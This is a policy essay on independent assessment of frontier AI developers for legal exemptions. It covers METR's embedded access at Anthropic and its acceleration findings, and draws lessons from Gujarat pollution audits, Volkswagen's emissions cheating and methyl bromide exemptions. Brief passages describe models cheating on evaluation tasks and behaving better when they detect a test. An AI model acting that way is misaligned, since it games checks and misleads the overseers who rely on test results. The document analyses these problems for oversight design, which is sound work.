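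If a model cheats on a task, it hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success may overstate its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly but taken a shortcut. The model's readiness to cheat is also a safety problem, which a single figure for ability doesn't show.

The highest estimate is more than 24 times the lowest. If a law exempted models with a time horizon below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify under one scoring rule but not the other two. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could pick the one that exempts its model. Any exemption that depends on a test score should therefore specify in advance how cheating is scored, and the assessor should also publish the results under the other rules.

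Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so a good result does not guarantee the same behaviour in ordinary use.

### AI Assurance Levels and compliance reviews

Readers of an assessment need to know how much the assessor relied on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Assessors get deeper access at each level, and this access can include model internals, training records, compute allocation, management records and staff interviews.

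| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What it can support | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
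| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Greater confidence across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception | Can rule out deception large enough to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

For the biological claim, an AAL-1 assessor could report that the model passed certain tests under stated conditions. At AAL-2, the assessor could also examine versions that only employees use, which may have fewer safeguards, and how well the company protects the weights. The assessor could rule out that the company had run a damaging test and hidden it only at AAL-4. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they rate their own field's best current practice at the lowest of their four levels.

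How long an assessment stays valid matters as well as its depth, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Assessors would examine slow-changing matters such as management periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. An exemption based on an assessment could lapse under the same conditions, for example when the company gives the model new tools.

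A compliance review, which Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. For the biological claim, the framework might require the company to test each new model before release and have a named executive approve the results. A reviewer can confirm both from dated records without judging the quality of the tests. This makes the review cheaper and its conclusion more certain, but a company can pass by writing an undemanding framework. The company can also change its framework, as Anthropic has done repeatedly.

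Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For deciding on exemptions, this is better than checking only against the company's policies, because the company doesn't write all the standards. Checking compliance with those policies is still a useful first step. If a company has skipped a test that its own framework requires, an assessor can find the safety case inadequate without running 3,000 trials.

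### METR's embedded staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, similar subjects can be redacted from METR's reports, though for architecture this covers only certain details.

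METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

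Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for assessors, and METR has the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report in the lowest tier. Anthropic therefore decides whether SecureBio can publish its specialist review of the kind of claim in the example above. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

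The ban on customer data also limits what an embedded evaluator can establish about claims involving biological weapons. The evaluator can examine how Anthropic's monitoring works and test it with invented requests, but can't independently confirm how often real users have tried to get help with a weapon, or how often they have succeeded.

### METR's November findings

METR's best-known findings about Anthropic came from a study of how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI. METR studied the company's research from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it.

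METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

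Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. An outsider with only the public models would have had less reason to think that progress had sped up.

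In informal polls, employees who used their company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR was right to do so, and it was consistent with its criticism of the 16-person survey in May, even though the answers to that survey were reassuring and these were alarming.

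The project's terms were less favourable to METR than those for its embedded staff. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

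His second reason is good, because publishing an account of what speeds up AI research would increase the risk METR was studying. But it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everybody. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator deciding on an exemption would need the full version to examine the evidence itself instead of trusting METR's judgement.

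METR held about 15 interviews with important staff, but these excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The information it didn't see might have changed its view again. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

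Even so, METR was able to check some of Anthropic's own claims against internal information. On the same day, it published a separate review of the section on automated research in the company's August risk report. METR had read the public and private versions, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Someone who had read only the public version could have questioned its reasoning but not compared it with what the company knew.

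The findings also bear on the threshold for "highly capable" models in Anthropic's scaling policy, which a model can cross by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her own reading of her colleagues' report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. A compliance review could not settle this from dated records, because someone first has to decide whether a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, is "dramatic".

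## Does independent assessment reduce gaming?

Independent assessment can reduce gaming, but its effect depends on who hires the assessors and whether anybody checks their work. No known controlled study has tested this for AI exemptions, so the best evidence comes from other regulated fields. When researchers in India changed who chose, paid and checked factories' pollution auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. But European carmakers gamed emissions tests for years even though outside bodies approved every model they sold.

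### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its licence for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

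Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

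- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

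Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported nearly 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only about 56 per cent within it. Many of the auditors' figures were suspiciously close to the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

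The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, mainly because they discharged less into the water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of those extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

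The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the regulator to act on them.

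The experiment can't show how much each new rule contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. They argue that each rule depended on the others. An auditor with higher pay but no checks could take the extra money without auditing more honestly, while one who faced checks but still depended on the factory for next year's contract would have a reason to stay lenient.

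When the accuracy bonus began a year later, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose sharply. That suggests the bonus helped, but no comparison group of plants kept the other three parts without the bonus. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately even at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

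About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. Even an honest auditor can't expose a plant that doesn't submit an audit. AI rules have the same weakness when developers can decide for themselves that the rules don't apply and stay silent, as companies did under New York's rule.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second team can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but two competent assessors may disagree about the same safety case. The 80 per cent reduction is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. The reason for the reduction should apply better, because an AI assessor that needs a developer's next contract has the same incentive to report favourably as the auditors in Gujarat did.

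### The gap between car tests and the road

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority has to approve it. Approval in one member country is valid in all the others, so carmakers could choose a convenient authority. They also usually chose and paid the laboratory that ran or witnessed the tests. In the test used until 2017, a car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers for about 20 minutes.

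The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures for cars with the fuel that drivers used. Real emissions from new cars were about 9 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and about 42 per cent above it in 2015, although outside bodies approved cars throughout those years.

Carmakers achieved much of this legally. They could test with a fully charged battery in a warm laboratory, use tyres that rolled unusually easily when measuring the car's resistance, and declare a figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one. They also designed engines to do well at the gentle speeds in the test. The laboratory could follow the procedure correctly and still report a figure that few drivers would match.

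Volkswagen also cheated illegally. Software in about 11 million of its diesel cars recognised the official test and cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, much more then than in ordinary driving. Europe's approval authorities missed it. In a study commissioned by the ICCT, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure emissions from Volkswagens on American roads. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

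Since September 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a nitrogen oxide test on public roads. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this test, and the EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. For comparison, 15 diesel cars that the ICCT studied in 2014 had averaged about seven times the limit on the road. Diesel cars approved under the new test are much cleaner in use.

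For carbon dioxide, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test but set no limit on emissions measured on the road. The ICCT estimates that the gap between official and real-world emissions in Germany began to widen again, from about 8 per cent for new cars in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2022. Data that the European Commission collected from fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 show a gap of about 20 per cent for ordinary petrol and diesel cars. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because people charged them less often than the test assumes.

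This is not a controlled comparison, because the Volkswagen scandal frightened the whole industry, and since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. But the same companies and authorities dealt with both kinds of emission, and only nitrogen oxides had a road limit, so the road test probably explains much of the difference.

An AI benchmark that developers know in advance has much the same weakness as the old car emissions test on rollers. A developer can train a model for it without breaking any rule, and an independent assessor who runs it correctly will still record an inflated score. A model that behaves better when it detects a test resembles Volkswagen's software, except that nobody has to program the model to do this. Assessors of AI exemptions therefore need new tests that the developer hasn't seen, and records of how the model behaves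 with real users.

### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers the closest precedent for exemptions from a hard cap. It required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used mainly to fumigate soil, from 2005. A government could ask for an exemption for a "critical use", but it had to show that:

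- going without the chemical would significantly disrupt a market;
- users had no alternative that was technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment;
- users had done everything feasible to reduce their use and emissions;
- existing stocks weren't enough;
- research into alternatives was under way.

An expert panel, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, examined the requests by crop and location and recommended an amount for each. It published standard doses, and an applicant that wanted more had to justify the difference. The treaty's member governments then decided together and normally approved an amount for a single year, so a grower couldn't rely in 2010 on having had no alternative in 2005.

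Developed countries had exemptions for about 16,000 tonnes in 2005. The United States had the largest share, about 9,550 tonnes. Its exemption for 2016 was about 235 tonnes, a fall of almost 98 per cent, and it requested no more exemptions after that.

Governments sometimes departed from the experts' advice or added to it. When they could not agree on the American request for 2005, they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and approved about 8,940 tonnes. They limited new production to about 7,660 tonnes, so users had to draw the rest from stocks. A regular meeting that November added about 610 tonnes, bringing the total to 9,550. In 2013 the governments sided with Canada over the panel and approved about 5 tonnes for strawberry plants. The panel had declined to recommend that amount because it thought the growers had alternatives. Overrides of that size did little harm, and the panel's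 published advice made them easy to see.

Better alternatives would have reduced demand anyway, so the panel's review can't explain the whole fall. A rough comparison is the same treaty's unlimited exemption for methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods just before shipment. Each government decides which uses qualify, and no panel has to approve them. World consumption for these purposes has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year. Ports may have fewer alternatives than farms, which would explain part of the difference.

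The quarantine exemption also gave governments a way to avoid applying for a critical-use exemption. The United States treated soil fumigation for some nursery plants as quarantine, while Australia and Canada asked for critical-use exemptions for strawberry plants. AI developers may also avoid strict review if only one of several exemptions requires it. In the EU, for example, a developer that doubts it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk has a reason to argue that its model isn't general-purpose, because that claim needs no approval.

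### Who would choose, pay and check AI assessors

All three cases had outside checks. The methyl bromide panel didn't depend on applicants for its income, and the Gujarat experiment ended that dependence for the auditors. In the old car tests, the makers hired the laboratories. Current American proposals for AI differ on the same points:

| Design | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who can recheck or overrule |
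|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | State regulator | Engineering colleges recheck 20 per cent of readings |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | The government, as employer | Not needed for its own staff | Commerce secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Probably the new regulator | Regulator must approve each release |
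| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Under secretary of commerce | Government can block dangerous models |
| California's SB 813 (2025 bill) | Developer | Developer | State attorney general | Attorney general can withdraw an assessor's status |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 bill) | Developer | Developer | State register | State receives complaints of misconduct |
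| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody with legal power |

The SAFE draft differs most from the old system in Gujarat. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet standards set by the government.

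A developer couldn't dismiss government evaluators or offer them a contract for next year. But the draft would still need a way to catch evaluators who make mistakes or whose superiors want a particular answer. Disputes over the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic show that a government can have its own reasons to favour or punish a company. A separate team could rerun some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

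Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model could go on sale, but would rely on independent verification organisations to test it. Mandatory approval gives the assessment consequences, which mattered in Gujarat, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable to the developer. Approval was mandatory for cars too, and carmakers responded by learning to pass the test. If the Act let developers choose their own verifiers, they would have strong reasons to look for lenient ones.

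The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach with fewer federal rules. The bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let a new under secretary of commerce license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the June draft of the bill called for two audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, penalties would take 50 days to reach the $50 million that a false claim might be worth.

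Licensing alone is a weak safeguard. The auditors in Gujarat could lose their licences, yet many still reported dirty factories as clean. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, places more hope in "a competitive market of independent verifiers" (Capitol Releases). But the Gujarat auditors also competed, mostly on price, until an audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Freedman adds that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. This condition matters more than competition. Someone has to measure each verifier's accuracy, and developers must not be able to drop an accurate verifier for giving bad news.

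Congress could still add that to FRONTIER. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision would let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal law does.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In early versions of the bill, certification gave a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A developer would then be buying legal protection from a body it had chosen, and a lenient certifier would attract more customers. The attorney general's power to withdraw a designation would help only if someone noticed the leniency, perhaps after an accident.

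AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors, restrict their conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct. These rules are useful in any audit market, but people can only report a false audit if they know it is false, and the developer and the auditor may be the only ones who do.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. A fixed yearly date prevents a developer from skipping an awkward year, but it could also let the developer prepare, as factories in Gujarat could by running their filters when they knew the auditor was coming. A few unannounced visits would reduce that risk. Like any compliance review, the audit wouldn't show whether the developer's safety plan works.

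The White House deadline is the earliest and least demanding. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord behind the deadline is voluntary and that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company can therefore choose, pay and replace its auditor. These auditors may still find real problems, especially if they value their reputations. But the arrangement has the same flaw as the old Gujarat system, in which companies also chose and paid their auditors, and it lacks that system's licensing requirement.

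Most designs that use private assessors focus on accreditation, which Gujarat and the European car tests already had. They do much less about the three measures the experiment added: assignment by someone other than the company being assessed, payment from a common fund, and repeat checks. A law could add all three and still use private assessors. For example, the regulator could assign the assessors and pay them from a fee charged to every large developer.

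The repeat checks would need some adjustment for AI. If five developers each had two audits a year, redoing a random fifth of the audits would mean repeating only two a year, and a dishonest assessor could easily escape detection for several years. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests within every audit. Suppose an assessor runs 100 tests and falsifies 10 results. A second team that reruns 20 tests at random has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one falsified test.

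### Cost, expertise, secrecy and capture

Independent assessment costs money and can delay a release. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. There is no comparable estimate for AI. If five companies each had 20 full-time evaluators at $500,000 a person, the total would be $50 million a year. That is half the $100 million training cost at which SB 1047 would have begun to cover a single model, so the largest developers could afford it.

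Small companies couldn't afford full assessments, which is a good reason to limit them to frontier developers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that under FRONTIER, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. Delay is harder to avoid than cost, but evaluators who already work inside a company can start testing before a model is finished.

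Money may not be enough, because few people can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. This supports the SAFE draft's approach, provided the government can pay enough to recruit from the same small pool of people as the companies.

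Brundage and colleagues suggest that private audit organisations share expertise by forming consortia or subcontracting specialist work. They also suggest that accreditation have tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. A biology group could then assess one part of a safety case without having to understand data-centre security.

A small pool of assessors also makes it impractical to assign a new one every year, because each needs months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in complex fields and suggested longer assignments. If no qualified assessor is available, the safest rule is to withhold the exemption until there is one. The EU's code of practice instead lets a provider skip outside testing after an unsuccessful search for an assessor.

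Scarce expertise may become a bigger problem as AI advances. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Her argument supports giving assessors more resources, and it is another reason for exemptions to expire, as they did for methyl bromide.

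Developers object that assessors could leak trade secrets or dangerous information. The concern is reasonable, since a frontier model's weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

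An assessment can be reliable even if it is kept from the public. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors sent their full reports to the factory and the regulator, and the colleges could repeat the measurements at the factory. False reporting fell without any new duty to publish. A developer can reasonably ask an assessor to keep secrets from its competitors, but a second assessor has to be able to see the same evidence, even if the developer objects, because otherwise nobody can check whether the first was right.

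The most serious objection is that large companies may capture both the assessors and the rules. An assessor with five possible clients can't afford to lose one. Its staff may hope for better-paid jobs at the companies they assess. The companies also help write the law. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

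Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. The two sides may agree, or they may have different kinds of audit in mind. A company that supports audits in general may still oppose random assignment, and its position on random assignment is better evidence of how much scrutiny it will accept.

Paying and assigning assessors centrally would remove the most direct form of capture. To address other forms, Brundage and colleagues propose that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, and that assessors disclose their financial ties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would have the final say over the new body's standards.

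The accounting model has a gap because American companies still choose and pay their auditors. When Congress reformed the system in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. AI has so few frontier developers that a regulator could assign every assessor itself, and starting that way would be easier than taking the choice away from companies later.
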